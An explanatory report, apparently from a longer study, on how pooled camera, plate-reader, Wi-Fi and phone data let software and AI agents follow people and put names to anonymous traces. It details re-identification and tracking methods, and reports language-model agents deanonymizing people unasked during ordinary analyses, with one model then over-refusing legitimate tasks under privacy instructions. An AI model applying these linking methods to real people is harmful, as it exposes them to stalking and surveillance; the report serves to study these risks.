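Small error rates compound over a long route. If each hand-off succeeds 95% of the time, the chance that ten in a row succeed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. For twenty, it is 36%. Raising the success rate of each hand-off to 99% would raise the chance for ten to 90%, so a small benchmark gain can determine whether an agent can follow someone across a whole city or only a neighborhood.

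This calculation simplifies by assuming that hand-offs fail independently and that one failure ends the search. In practice, rain or darkness can spoil several cameras at once, and an agent that misses the woman on one camera may pick her up on the next. It is more likely to recover if it detects that it has lost her. If it has instead switched to another woman in a green coat, it may follow the wrong person through the remaining hand-offs without further error.

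Vehicles are easier to follow where plate readers can see them. A plate number either matches or does not, so one clear reading can let an agent find a car it had lost, however many similar cars are in town. Between plate readers, a car can be harder to follow than a person, because thousands of others may have the same shape and color.

*Refer-CityFlow and M3Track* (2026) presents a system that tracks vehicles based on a plain-language request. A language model breaks the request into tasks, and other software finds and tracks vehicles of the right type and color. If the request gives a time window, the system applies it to the main camera and extends it by ten seconds on either side for the others, to catch vehicles travelling between cameras. The full benchmark has 40 cameras, but the published tracking results come from a scenario with four. They show that the parts can work together,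 but provide little evidence of how well the system would work in a city with thousands of cameras.

### IoT-Brain: choosing which cameras to consult

Most matching research assumes the right video is already available. *IoT-Brain* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), presented at the MobiCom conference in October, studies the earlier decision of which sensors to switch on and when. One of its sample requests is for help finding a wallet lost between the library and the gym. The agent has to work out the route between the two places and find the cameras that cover it.

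They treat this as a trade-off. A good plan maximizes

quality of the reconstructed route − *λ* × cost,

where the cost includes the number of cameras, how long they run and how much their views overlap, and *λ* sets how much the cost matters. Suppose that one plan covers 90% of a route with 12 cameras, another covers 80% with five, and each camera costs 0.02. The larger plan scores 0.90 − 0.24 = 0.66 and the smaller one 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70, so the agent should choose the smaller one.

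Zhou and colleagues first tested a language model on its own, giving it 373 requests about five real buildings. When it received the map as raw OpenStreetMap code, its plans covered almost none of the required paths. When they rewrote the map in readable form, with places and connections spelled out, its plans still covered only 26% of the path on requests that involved several areas. The model could name the right places but often failed to join doors, corridors and stairs into a route that someone could walk. Up to 45% of the sensor coverage also overlapped, which wasted resources. Newer models may well do better, but a plausible route through a door that does not exist would mislead any agent that failed to check it.

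**Checking each step against a map.** IoT-Brain makes the model test its assumptions before it uses any camera. Zhou and colleagues explain the process with a request about a white backpack that someone lost on the way from the fourth floor of a library to a laboratory in a hospital:

1. The language model picks out the places in the request and adds those it implies, such as the library's elevator.
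2. It puts them in order, as a route that a person could have walked.
3. It lists what it has assumed, for example that a certain exit leads toward the hospital.
4. It checks each assumption by running small programs that look up doors, paths and camera coverage on the map. If the library has several exits, it keeps the one that connects to the hospital. It also saves the answer for later requests.
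5. It writes a script that calls a standard optimization program, which picks the smallest set of cameras that covers the route.
6. A vision-language model finds the backpack in an early frame. Matching software then looks for it on the following cameras, and another program predicts when it should arrive at each one, so that the camera can start just in time. The search stops once the vision-language model judges that the request has been met.

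The language model interprets the request, and ordinary software handles the geometry and counting, which it does more reliably than the model.

To test the system, Zhou and colleagues built a benchmark called TopoSense-Bench, a digital copy of a university campus with 33 buildings, 161 floor plans and 2,510 cameras, along with 5,250 requests. Experts wrote about 200 templates for each level of difficulty, a language model generated thousands of variations, and experts checked each variation. Nearly half of the requests are about a single area, for example how many people are in a conference hall. The hardest 14% involve a route that runs both indoors and outdoors.

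IoT-Brain succeeded on 46.1% of these hardest requests, compared with 6.2% for a planner that wrote its whole plan in advance without checking it. IoT-Brain also beat the strongest rival, which could back out of one path and try another, by 37.6%, while taking about half as long and using far less text. The rival's success rate was about 33.5% if the 37.6% is a relative gain, or 8.5% if it means percentage points. All the systems used the same language models and tools, so the difference came from how they planned.

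The map checks made the biggest difference. Without them, success on requests that spanned several areas fell below 10%. This fits what Kim and colleagues found about maps of travel times. The camera map is therefore a natural place to start for anyone who wants to limit what such agents can do.

Zhou and colleagues then tested the system live on a campus with 2,510 cameras, using 587 recorded routes. They compared it with two simpler methods. One switched on the next camera based on an assumed constant walking speed. The other switched on every camera that might be relevant.

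| Method | Tasks completed | Average time | Data sent | Frames processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant walking speed | 3.6% | 403 s | 0.138 GB | 179 |
| All relevant cameras | 65.6% | 928 s | 0.540 GB | 704 |
| IoT-Brain | 49.8% | 414 s | 0.131 GB | 166 |

IoT-Brain completed about three-quarters as many tasks as the method that used every relevant camera, while using about a quarter as much data. Even with all those cameras on, a third of the tasks failed, so better planning alone would not make the system reliable. Zhou and colleagues attribute the remaining failures mainly to vague requests, and also to poor light and blocked views.

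The paper presents the small number of cameras as a benefit for privacy, because the system records only where and when it needs to. The planning model also receives labels such as "Sensor_01" instead of video. Both points are fair, but if following one person takes a quarter of the data, the same network can carry four times as many searches. On a campus where the cameras record all day anyway, better planning might mainly lead to more people being followed.

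Zhou and colleagues report no test of a user who wants to follow someone else. Their sample requests come from people who have lost a notebook or want to retrace their own steps. But "Track my path from the west gate to the tennis court" requires the same work as tracking an ex-partner along that route, and the design they describe includes no check on whose path it is. The requests also usually tell the agent where the route began and ended, whereas a stalker or a secret police force often wants to find out where someone went, which is harder. No one in the tests tried to avoid the cameras. The success rates could therefore be too high for a hostile search, but they are not evidence that people are protected from one, because no safeguard was tested.

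### Following people without seeing a face

None of the matching described so far needs a clear view of a face, and some sensors cannot capture one at all. A depth camera on the ceiling measures the distance to each point below it, which gives the outline of a person's head and shoulders. In a 2026 competition with 148 teams, the system by Nir and colleagues matched people between such depth images with a rank-1 accuracy of 97.2%. When it searched depth images for the person in an ordinary overhead color image, its rank-1 accuracy was 91.5%. People wore the same clothes throughout, which makes the task easier.

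An agent can compare voices much as it compares images, by turning each recording into an embedding. Nir and colleagues suggest that their training method might extend to recognizing speakers. Zhou and colleagues argue that IoT-Brain could plan for microphones if engineers replaced each camera's field of view with a microphone's range. Neither group tested its idea. Tracking by voice also requires separating one voice from the noise of a busy street, and it works only for people who talk.

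Gait, the way a person walks, can be measured whenever someone moves. Cameras can record it, and so can Wi-Fi, because radio signals bounce off and pass through a moving body, and the resulting changes in the signal differ slightly from person to person. *BFId* (Todt, Morsbach and Strufe, 2025), a study from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany, tested whether ordinary Wi-Fi traffic carries enough of this information to recognize someone.

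They used beamforming, which lets an access point aim its signal at each device. The access point needs regular reports from the devices on how its signal is reaching them. The devices send these reports unencrypted, so anyone within range can collect them with ordinary hardware and without the network's password. The person walking by does not need to carry a phone.

Todt and colleagues recorded 197 people and obtained usable reports for 161 of them. Each person walked through the room 40 times at a normal pace, and a typical walk produced about 40 reports. The researchers trained a simple neural network on 80% of the walks and tested it on the rest. It identified the right person 99.5% of the time, while guessing would have been right less than 1% of the time. It also worked well when people carried a backpack or a crate, or walked faster. To check that the network had not just learned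 the conditions in the room during each person's visit, the researchers tested it on recordings of the empty room made just before people came in. It could not match these to the right visitors.

This is strong evidence that Wi-Fi can recognize people, since only one of the earlier Wi-Fi methods the researchers reviewed had tried to tell apart more than 50. But the conditions were favorable. The participants came from a student panel, had an average age of 23, and wore no baggy clothes, skirts, dresses or heels. Each took part for an hour at most, so the test does not show whether the network could recognize them a month later. The researchers also generated heavy Wi-Fi traffic to get as many reports as possible, although accuracy fell only slightly when they discarded some. The network only had to choose among people it had been trained on, and the researchers did not test it on strangers.

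The most important limit for following someone across a city is that the network recognized people poorly from positions it had not been trained on. When it was trained on signals from one position in the room and tested on another, accuracy was mostly below 5%. It exceeded 25% only between two receivers mounted one above the other. A signal pattern learned in one café would probably be useless in the next, so this kind of Wi-Fi sensing cannot yet take over tracking from a camera, though it can recognize a regular visitor at a fixed spot.

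A pooled system could get around part of this limit. The attack needs some labeled examples, which Todt and colleagues suggest getting from the phones people usually carry. A camera near the access point could also supply the labels. Each time the cameras followed the woman in the green coat past the café, the system could store the Wi-Fi pattern of her walk and label it as hers. After enough visits, it might recognize her there even if the camera were off or she wore a different coat. The Karlsruhe study didn't test this, but it would only require linking separate sensors, which pooled systems are built to do.

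## How much easier does pooling make it to put a name to anonymous data?

An agent can follow the woman in the green coat all afternoon without learning who she is. To name her, someone needs enough facts to tell her apart from everyone else, and a source that ties those facts to a name. Pooling can supply both. It also makes naming her harder in one way, because a search of the whole city compares her with far more people than a search of one station, and more of them will resemble her.

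### Counting the people who fit a description

Suppose a description fits a share *p* of a population of *N* people. The expected number of other people who fit it is

(*N* − 1) × *p*.

In a city of one million, suppose two facts about a person each apply to one resident in 1,000. If the facts are independent, meaning that knowing one does not change the odds of the other, both apply to one resident in a million, so about one other resident should fit. A third independent fact that applies to one resident in 100 lowers the expected number of other residents who fit to 0.01.

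These numbers are averages. When the expected number of other people who fit is 1, there is a 37% chance that nobody else fits, and a random pick from everyone who fits will be right about 63% of the time. When the expected number is 0.01, the pick will be right more than 99% of the time.

Facts about real people are seldom independent. Suppose one person in 1,000 wears a hospital uniform, and one in 1,000 gets off a bus at the hospital at 6:45. If a fifth of the people in uniform take that bus, the two facts together fit 200 people instead of one. Now add a staff parking permit, which one resident in 100 holds. If half of those 200 people hold one, 100 people still fit, where the simple multiplication predicted almost nobody. The correct calculation multiplies the share with the first fact by the share of *those people* with the second, and so on:

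*p* = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

Correlation can also make someone easier to find. Few people in hospital uniforms are at the container port at midnight, so that combination narrows the search more than multiplying the share of people in uniform by the share at the port would suggest. Pooling therefore helps most when the feeds cover unrelated parts of a person's life, because feeds that overlap, such as ten cameras along the same commuter route, mostly repeat one fact.

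### Four places and times

Records of where people were and when are very distinctive. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Verleysen and colleagues, 2013) examined 15 months of phone records from 1.5 million people, which gave each person's location by the hour and the nearest antenna. Four of these place-and-time points were enough to single out 95% of the people. Researchers use the term "unicity" for the share of people in a dataset whom a few known points single out.

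Making the data coarser did little to protect anonymity. Uniqueness fell roughly as the one-tenth power of resolution, so data ten times coarser would keep about 79% of their uniqueness.

Critics replied that high unicity comes from small datasets, and that people would be hard to single out in a national one. One of them, El Emam, estimated that four points would single out only about 1% of people in a dataset of some 20 million. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021) tested this in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, using three months of phone records from a million people. Three known points singled out 98% of people in a dataset of 100,000 and 93% in the full million. Four points singled out 98% of the million.

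They also tried El Emam's method on their own data. It starts from the unicity of a sample and assumes that everyone in the full population is either unique or matches exactly one other person. From a sample of 200,000 people, it predicted that two points would single out 30% of the million people, but the real figure was about 70%.

For larger populations they had to rely on a model, from which they estimated that four points would single out 93% of people in a country of 60 million. Their mathematical lower bound, which needs fewer assumptions, is only 22%, though it rises to 87% with five points. When they varied the model's inputs for a population of 20 million, the four-point estimate fell as low as 43%. The critics' 1% looks wrong, but the true figure for a whole country could be well below 93%.

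The model also provides a measured example of the correlation problem. When Farzanehfar and colleagues assigned each simulated person places from all over the map instead of a cluster of neighboring ones, the model overestimated unicity. The places a real person visits are correlated, since someone who lives in a suburb probably shops there too.

A camera records place to within meters and time to within a second, so one sighting is more distinctive than one phone record. But calculating unicity requires each person's points to be joined into one trace first. A phone company can join them by account number, while a camera network that can't read a license plate has to match sightings across cameras, which introduces errors.

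### Phones and transit cards in Singapore

Unicity concerns a person within one dataset, whereas pooling raises the question of whether software can find the same person in two datasets that share no names or account numbers. *Towards matching user mobility traces in large-scale datasets* (Kondor, Hashemian and colleagues, 2018) is the largest attempt to estimate a person's chance of a correct match, which it calls "matchability".

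The study used two sets of records from Singapore, covering the same week in spring 2011. One came from the country's largest phone network and held 485 million records of 2.8 million users, each marking a call or text and the antenna that handled it. The other recorded 71 million taps of 3.3 million transit cards as passengers got on and off buses and trains.

A card tap and a phone record count as a match if one person could plausibly have made both, which usually means within 500 meters and ten minutes of each other. During a ride, the limits are two kilometers and five minutes. If a phone is in use across town when someone taps the card, the two cannot belong to the same person, and the software permanently rules out the pair. Kondor and colleagues call this conflict an alibi. For each card, the software then picks the phone with the most matches among those without an alibi. The search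 took about 40 hours on a mid-range server.

Nobody could check the answers, because the researchers had no list of which card belonged to which phone. They estimated the success rate instead. Suppose a rider's card and phone really do share *m* matching records. The software finds the right phone if no stranger's phone has *m* or more matches by chance. If *q* is the probability that one stranger's phone does, the probability that none of the network's *n* phones does is

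(1 − *q*)ⁿ.

With 2.84 million phones, the success rate is very sensitive to *q*, the chance that a stranger matches that well. If *q* is one in a million, the software succeeds only 6% of the time. At one in ten million, it succeeds 75% of the time. Each extra shared record makes *q* much smaller, so longer observation helps a lot. Kondor and colleagues estimated *q* from how often phones and cards matched in the data, then averaged over the number of records a real pair would be likely to share.

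| Length of records | All riders | Typical riders | Typical riders, leaving out the least active phone users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 8.1% | 16.8% | 21.8% |
| 2 weeks (extrapolated) | 16.6% | 37.2% | 48.8% |
| 3 weeks (extrapolated) | 22.3% | 48.3% | 63.5% |
| 4 weeks (extrapolated) | 25.9% | 55.1% | 72.5% |

Typical riders here made 30 to 49 taps a week, or about two to four trips a day. The last column also leaves out a few phones with implausibly heavy use. Only the first row uses a full set of records. The other rows are based on the assumptions that shared records accumulate steadily and that success depends on their number as it did within the first week. On Kondor and colleagues' fitted curve, the success rate is about 13% with four expected shared records, 54% with eight and 90% with sixteen.

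The estimates could be wrong in either direction. The calculation treats strangers' matches as independent, but a couple who commute together can produce matching records daily, and the software could easily mistake one's phone for the other's. But people may also be more likely to use their phones just before or after a trip, which would give real pairs more shared records than the model predicts. Kondor and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound on what a better algorithm could do, because theirs gives a match at a crowded station the same weight as one at a remote bus stop.

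The success rates also assume that the rider is in the phone data. The network had a little over 45% of the market, so many riders used another company. For them, the software could still return a best match, but that match would always be wrong. Anyone using this search in practice would need a way to recognize those cases.

The records were also sparse by today's standards, covering only calls and texts. A smartphone connects to the network far more often, even when nobody is using it. If each phone left a record about every half hour, the estimated success rate for typical riders would be 46% after one week and almost 90% after two. If both datasets had roughly hourly records, the estimate would be 95.6% after one week. Sensor density therefore matters more than the matching method, and pooling increases it by adding points along each person's route.

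### Matching without overlapping dates

The Singapore method needs both sets of records to cover the same days, but people's habits also make it possible to match records from different periods. Tournier and de Montjoye (2022), in *Expanding the attack surface*, tested this kind of "profiling attack" on the phone records of half a million people. The anonymous dataset covered ten weeks, and the attacker knew where the target had been during the following five weeks, so no records overlapped.

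The software summarizes each person's records as a profile of where the person tends to be at what times of the week. To compare two profiles, it mixes them and measures how much uncertainty the mixing adds. Mixing profiles from two periods of one person's life adds little uncertainty, because home and work stay the same, while mixing two strangers' profiles adds more. The software picks the profile that adds the least as the match.

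The method picked the right person 79% of the time, and 93% of the time the right person was among its top ten matches. Its confidence scores were also fairly reliable. When its confidence was above 95%, it was wrong in just under 5% of cases. This makes the method more useful to an attacker, who can ignore the doubtful matches and act on the rest.

Accuracy fell slowly as records aged, by about 0.9 percentage points for each extra week between the two periods. Adding random errors averaging 600 meters to every location lowered accuracy only to 71%. Errors averaging two kilometers, which would spoil the data for many legitimate uses, still left it at 59%.

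The same method identified 65% of customers in a dataset of online grocery orders from 85,000 people, so habits other than travel can also reveal who someone is.

Deleting records quickly therefore protects people less than it seems to. Even if a city keeps plate reads for only 30 days, someone with a named copy of last year's phone records could compare the routines in the two sets. How well this works between different kinds of sensor is uncertain. Tournier and de Montjoye expect their method to carry over, but both sets of records in their test came from the same phone network. Cameras on a few downtown streets would capture much less of someone's week than a phone network does.

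### What happens as the gallery grows

Almost any identification method can look good in a test with a few hundred people, but a city needs to know how well the method works when it searches a gallery of a million people. *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) describes a way to forecast this from small tests.

They start from anonymity sets. An anonymity set is a group of people whom the known facts cannot tell apart. If four people share the same age, sex and postcode, and those are the only facts, each has a one in four chance of being picked correctly. Correctness, written *κ*, is the average of these chances over everyone in the gallery:

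*κ* = (1/*n*) × Σ 1/|*S*(*x*)|,

where *n* is the number of people and |*S*(*x*)| is the size of person *x*'s anonymity set. Take ten people, of whom four are unique, two share a description, and the other four share another. Correctness is (4 × 1 + 2 × ½ + 4 × ¼) / 10 = 0.6. Each set contributes exactly 1 to the sum, however large it is, so correctness is just the number of different descriptions divided by the number of people. It stays high only if newcomers keep bringing new descriptions.

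Two parameters determine how fast correctness falls. Entropy, *h*, measures in bits how much the known facts distinguish people on average. Tail complexity, *γ*, reflects how long new rare descriptions keep appearing. Correctness declines gradually when *γ* is high, because there are always more unusual people. If *γ* is low, rare descriptions run out, and correctness can drop suddenly after a long stretch of good results.

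The two-parameter scaling law closely fits 476 curves from real and synthetic data. In one example, a method is right 99% of the time among 100 people and 80% among 1,000. The law forecasts 21% among 10,000, far below the 61% expected if accuracy had fallen by another 19 points.

It also explains why a popular rule of thumb fails. People sometimes argue that 33 bits of information are enough to identify anyone on Earth, because 2³³ is about 8.6 billion. That would be true if every possible description were equally common, but some are much more common than others. Rocher and colleagues calculate that even 40 bits could identify anything from 45% to 99% of the world's people, depending on *γ*.

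Their forecasts separate methods that look equally good in a small test:

| What the method compares | Behavior in large populations |
|---|---|
| Faces in photographs | Falls slowly; forecast of 62% correct among all 7.53 billion people |
| Settings and fonts of a web browser | Falls slowly; forecast of 75% correct among 4 billion devices |
| Patterns of contact between phones | Falls fast beyond 100 to 1,000 people |
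| Writing style | Falls fast beyond 100 to 1,000 people |

The figure for faces needs a wide margin of error because it is extrapolated from a test on one million faces to a gallery about 7,500 times larger. Rocher and colleagues compared forecasts with known results for machine-learning methods such as face recognition. The typical error was 10 percentage points when the gallery was ten times larger than the test, 18 when it was 100 times larger and 23 when it was 1,000 times larger. The contrast between faces and writing style is more reliable than the exact percentages.

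Pooling increases both the size of the gallery and the number of known facts. Suppose a camera's description of the woman fits one person in 10,000. In a district of 50,000 people, about five others fit it. If the police connect the cameras of the whole city, the gallery rises to a million and about 100 others fit, so she is harder to identify from this feed alone. If the system then adds a transit tap at a certain gate and minute, which applies to only one in 1,000 of those people, the expected number of others falls to 0.1. The extra fact reduces the number of lookalikes by a factor of 1,000, which far outweighs the 20-fold increase from the larger gallery.

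Pooling makes identification easier mainly because each new independent fact about a person can cut the number of people who match the data by a factor of hundreds, while adding people to the dataset increases that number only in proportion. The advantage shrinks when a new feed repeats what the old ones recorded, or when matching errors attach someone else's records to the person.

### Where the name comes from

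The woman may be the only person in the city who was at four particular places at four particular times, but a stranger who knows only that still doesn't know who she is. Critics of re-identification research are right that unicity measures only a condition for identification. To name her, an attacker also needs a second source that names people, includes her and shares some facts with the nameless data.

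In *Practical and Ready-to-Use Methodology to Assess the re-identification Risk*, Sondeck and Laurent (2025) rate each fact by its "exposure", meaning how easily someone could find it in another dataset. Age, sex and country get the highest rating because they appear in so many datasets. Location data also belong in the highest category, while blood type gets the lowest rating. Two people may be equally unique in a hospital's records, one by age and nationality and the other by blood type, but an outsider has a much better chance of naming the first.

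The requirement that the source include the target is easy to overlook, and failing it produces false names. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, express it in a formula. Let *π* be the share of targets who are in the named source at all. The share of the proposed names that are right is then

*π* × *T* / (*π* × *T* + *π* × *F* + (1 − *π*) × *G*),

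where *T* is how often the method correctly names someone who is in the source, *F* is how often it gives such a person the wrong name, and *G* is how often it names someone who is not in the source. Suppose *T* is 50%, *F* is 2% and *G* is 1%. If every target is in the source, 96% of the names are right. If only one target in 100 is, 33% are right, although the method itself has not changed. A police department that compares everyone who walks through a square with a short list of wanted people is in the second situation.

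Publishers of anonymous data have often failed to foresee a second source that could put names to it. *Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data* describes two well-known cases. Researchers identified users in a set of anonymous Netflix ratings by comparing them with reviews on the film site IMDb. New York published taxi records without passengers' names, but paparazzi photographs of celebrities often showed the cab's number, so people could look up those celebrities' rides.

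According to the review *Mobile Network Data for Public Health*, Zang and colleagues showed that someone with a list of home and work addresses could identify up to 35% of a phone network's users from their two most visited antennas.

In these cases an attacker had to find the named source. A pooled police system often already contains one. The vehicle register links a license plate to an owner. Fusus can connect to building access systems, where a badge usually belongs to a named employee. Police case files and dispatch logs contain names, addresses and phone numbers. Some transit cards are registered to a person. The cameras may not reveal the name of the woman in the green coat, but if she opens an office door with a badge at 9:02 and a lobby camera sees her do it, the system can attach the badge holder's name to her whole route and to any earlier routes it has matched to her.

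Feeds that contain no names can still help to identify someone. Suppose a café's camera records a woman while a receiver there picks up the identifiers of 50 devices. One is hers, and the other 49 belong to strangers who each have a 10% chance of being there on any of her later visits. After her second visit, about five of the strangers' devices will have been present both times. On average, 0.5 will have been present at all of her first three visits, and 0.05 at all of her first four. The system has then linked her face or her walk to her phone without being given her name. *Nowhere to Hide* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2020) studies this kind of identity leakage between people's biometrics and their devices. In practice, some phones hide or change their identifiers, and friends who always come together would be hard to tell apart.

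Once a face is linked to a phone, a single record that identifies the phone's owner is enough to put a name to the face. That record could be an advertising database entry that pairs the phone with a home address, or the log of a 911 call the owner once made. The person who linked the café's two sensors may not have intended this, or even know that the other record exists.

Some pooled systems contain no feed that holds names. A city that combines traffic counts, air quality readings and gunshot detectors holds little that could identify a passer-by, however many of these sensors it adds. A network of cameras without plate reading, face recognition or any link to registers can follow people without telling its operators who they are, though a police officer may still recognize a neighbor on screen. The risk of identification therefore depends less on the number of feeds than on whether one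 of them holds names and covers the same places and times as the feeds that don't.

Removing names does not always protect people, even when nobody can tell them apart. Sondeck and Laurent give the example of three patients in their twenties with the same illness. Anyone who knows that a man in his twenties is among them learns his diagnosis without knowing which record is his. Similarly, if a system is tracking a woman and cannot tell which of four people in green coats she is, but all four went into the same clinic, it still reveals where she went.

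Attackers may also use facts about places instead of people. In *Breaking Anonymity at Scale*, Mishra, Cunche and Arcolezi (2025) used patterns of population density and of activity over time to attack a published dataset of the anonymized movements of 100,000 people in Japan. They argue that the anonymization failed to protect the users' sensitive attributes. Population density is public, so the publisher of a dataset cannot withhold it from attackers.

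### Language models that do the linking

Until recently, the skilled work needed to put names to anonymous data also helped protect it. Someone had to notice that two datasets overlapped, decide which facts to compare, write the matching software and check the results by hand. An agent can now do much of this from a request in plain language.

Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, first repeated the Netflix attack with language models. They gave an agent the rating histories of 1,000 anonymous users and a few of one user's ratings, with errors added to the scores and dates. Given only two ratings, an agent using GPT-5 found the right user 79% of the time. The original hand-built method did so 56% of the time, or 60% when it allowed larger errors in the dates. Claude 4.5 did slightly worse than the original method, at 53%, and its results varied widely between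 runs.

With eight ratings, all of them were right at least 97% of the time. The models were therefore more accurate than the old method only when data were scarce. With more data, the difference was that nobody had to design the attack.

Ko and colleagues then built a test closer to pooled sensor data. An agent received two tables of ten records each, one with names or customer numbers and one without. Exactly one person appeared in both. In a third of the cases, the clues were places and times of the kind a building's access system might record, such as when people started work and entered restricted areas. The researchers made each request in three ways and used 20 pairs of tables for the place-and-time clues.

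| What the user asked for | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary analysis that used both tables | 25% | 25% | 70% |
| Any person who appears in both | 40% | 90% | 85% |
| The nameless record of one named person | 60% | 65% | 95% |

The percentages show how often the agent linked the right two records. In the top row, nobody had asked it to identify anyone. The task might be to find out whether two kinds of behavior go together, and the agent linked an anonymous record to a known person as a step toward the answer. In a pooled system, an analyst who asks which entrances are busiest before 7 a.m. could get a report that names the cleaner who arrives then.

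The tables make this look easier than it would be in a city. Two lists of ten people give only 100 possible pairs, one of which is right, and the researchers built in clues that singled out the person. Rocher and colleagues' work gives reason not to assume that such scores would hold in a gallery of a million people. The finding that does carry over is that the models often linked records without being asked, and mostly complied when asked. Instructions to protect privacy cut the linking to near zero for GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, although Claude 4.5 then also failed at many legitimate tasks.

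Lermen and colleagues tested much larger galleries, using text. They took 987 people who had publicly linked their LinkedIn profile to an account on the forum Hacker News, removed the links and other direct identifiers, and used software to search for each person's account among about 89,000. The software worked much like the systems that match people on camera. One model summarized each account, the software converted the summaries to embeddings, and a quick comparison picked out the 100 closest accounts. A language model then chose the best candidate, and a stronger model checked the choice.

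The system found 45% of the people when it was set to answer only if it was very sure, so that 99% of its matches were right. An adaptation of the Netflix method found 0.1%. At a looser setting, with 90% of matches right, the system found 68% of people in a gallery of 1,000 and 55% in the full gallery. Extending that trend gives a rough estimate of 45% for a million accounts.

Lermen and colleagues' system mainly used what people had written, such as their jobs, cities and interests, rather than their writing style. This is why these results only seem to conflict with the forecast that style stops identifying people in groups larger than about 1,000. A finding that some kind of data is safe at scale therefore applies only to the methods tested on it. A better method of analysing the same text or video can reveal facts that the earlier method ignored.

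The test probably overstates how often an attack would succeed on someone who wanted to stay hidden, because people who link their forum account to their professional profile have little reason to be careful about what they post. Lermen and colleagues expect the rate of wrong guesses to carry over to other people better than the rate of successes.

In a separate test, an agent with web search worked from a summary of each person's posts, again without direct identifiers. It named 67% of 338 Hacker News users, and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each person's search cost $1 to $4, so trying to name 1,000 people would cost at most $4,000. A human investigator might need hours for each person.

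Neither group gave its agents camera footage or plate reads, so these figures do not measure how often a pooled sensor system would identify someone. But such systems already turn video into written records with a time, a place and a description, which language models can search and compare. Sensor records usually contain fewer personal details than years of forum posts, but many more places and times, which people cannot choose to leave out as they can with a post.

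## What can combined feeds reveal that no single feed shows?

When software joins sightings of a person into one trace, the trace can show how they live as well as who they are. It can suggest where they sleep and work, whom they meet, whether anyone is at home, and when they break from their routine. A single camera seldom records any of this directly. Software infers it from repetition and gaps in the records, and police can then search for a pattern of behavior without having a suspect in mind.

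### Routines

A network of plate readers can roughly locate a driver's home without a camera on that street, because the last reader to record the car at night and the first to record it in the morning are usually nearby. A long weekday gap between two other sightings suggests a workplace. Software can find both just by sorting the sightings by hour and day of the week and counting which places recur.

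Less frequent habits take more records to detect. Suppose a plate reader near a mosque has recorded a car six times, always on a Friday. If the driver's trips were spread evenly over the week, the odds of that would be about one in 118,000. But these records don't distinguish a worshipper from someone who shops at a Friday market next door. Similarly, a car recorded near a clinic may belong to a customer of a bank in the same building. A second feed, such as a camera at the entrance, can show where the driver goes.

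Security agencies call this kind of summary a "pattern of life". The US Border Patrol's system builds these summaries from license plate reads that show where drivers go, how often they approach the border and how quickly they return home, according to the San Antonio Observer's *Border Patrol’s Roadway Surveillance Flags Ordinary Trips As ‘Suspicious’ And Triggers Detentions*. OPB's *Lawmakers question legality of Border Patrol license plate reader program* (2025) reports that the agency also had access to plate data from other government agencies and from private companies.

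Civil rights groups are suing over a network of nearly 600 license plate readers in Westchester County, north of New York City, alleging that it records the "daily habits" of millions of people. The county's database holds 1.6 billion scans, and more than 50 outside agencies have received data from it, Insurance Journal (2026) reports.

Agencies therefore do infer routines from pooled plate readers, but these accounts don't measure how often the inferences are right. The mosque and clinic examples illustrate the same method but are not documented uses of either system.

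### Ties between people

Two people who keep turning up together may know each other. Software can look for such pairs by counting how often two cars pass the same camera within a minute of each other, then comparing that count with the number expected by chance.

Suppose two strangers each drive past the same traffic camera once during a two-hour morning rush, at random times. On any given day, they have about a 1.7% chance of passing it within a minute of each other. Over 20 working days, this should happen about 0.3 times, so four times would look like a pattern. But if the same 5,000 cars use the road each morning, they form 12.5 million pairs, and about 3,700 of those pairs would pass within a minute of each other at least four times by chance alone. Real commuters tend to leave at the same time each day, which would add many more such pairs.

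Combining feeds from different places and times can show whether two cars seen together on a commute also appear together elsewhere. If they are seen together at a beach on Sunday and outside a hospital at 2 a.m., a shared commute no longer explains the pattern.

Flock already sells this kind of search. The ACLU article *Surveillance Company Flock Now Using AI to Report Us to Police* (Stanley, 2025) describes Flock's "Convoy Search", which finds vehicles that often appear together on camera. A detective could use it to find a robber's lookout car. This is the same kind of search as in the example of the gray car behind the red van, but it covers a much longer stretch of records. Another Flock feature alerts police when cameras detect a suspect vehicle in several states.

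Police need further data to turn links between vehicles into links between people. 404 Media's *License Plate Reader Company Flock Is Building a Massive People Lookup Tool* reports, from leaked company slides and messages, that Flock's next step was to "jump from LPR to person" using people-search tools and data brokers. Police could then go from a vehicle's owner to a spouse or other associates. Association mapping on pooled plate readers is thus a commercial product, though Stanley objects that outsiders know nothing about how often Flock's algorithms are wrong.

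### Activity indoors

Electricity use can show what people do at home. Each appliance changes a home's total consumption by a characteristic amount when it switches on or off, and software can identify the appliance from these changes. George Hart described the technique in *Nonintrusive Appliance Load Monitoring* (1992), long before most homes had smart meters.

An electricity meter reveals more when it takes readings more often. A 2-kilowatt kettle that runs for three minutes uses 0.1 kilowatt-hours. With readings every few seconds, it appears as a sharp, easily recognized block. In a 15-minute total, it looks the same as a 400-watt device that ran the whole time. Coarse readings can still suggest when a household gets up, goes to bed or leaves for a week.

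Apthorpe, Reisman and Feamster showed in *A Smart Home is No Castle* (2017) that an observer could infer what people were doing from the internet traffic rates of other home devices, such as a sleep monitor and a security camera, even though the devices encrypted their data.

Combining indoor and outdoor feeds would allow new conclusions about who is at home. If a plate reader records a household's only car leaving at 8:05 and electricity readings show the oven coming on at noon, someone else is probably at home. If the car is gone and electricity use stays flat, the house is probably empty, and a burglar could use that information. The same combination could help a person who lives alone, because a car in the driveway and no sign of breakfast might justify a welfare check. These examples are extrapolations. Researchers have demonstrated the indoor inferences on separate feeds, and electricity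 readings are not among the listed sources of any police system described so far.

### Departures from the usual pattern

Software can also estimate how often each kind of event occurs for a vehicle, a building or a road, and flag events that are improbable by those estimates. Combining feeds lets it flag two events that are ordinary on their own but unusual together.

Suppose that over the last 90 nights, a van stopped at a warehouse's back gate on nine nights, and someone opened the storeroom after midnight on nine nights. Neither log looks odd on its own. If the events were unrelated, we would expect them to coincide on about one night. If they coincided on all nine, the software should raise an alert. The cause might be theft, or a night delivery that nobody had entered in the software.

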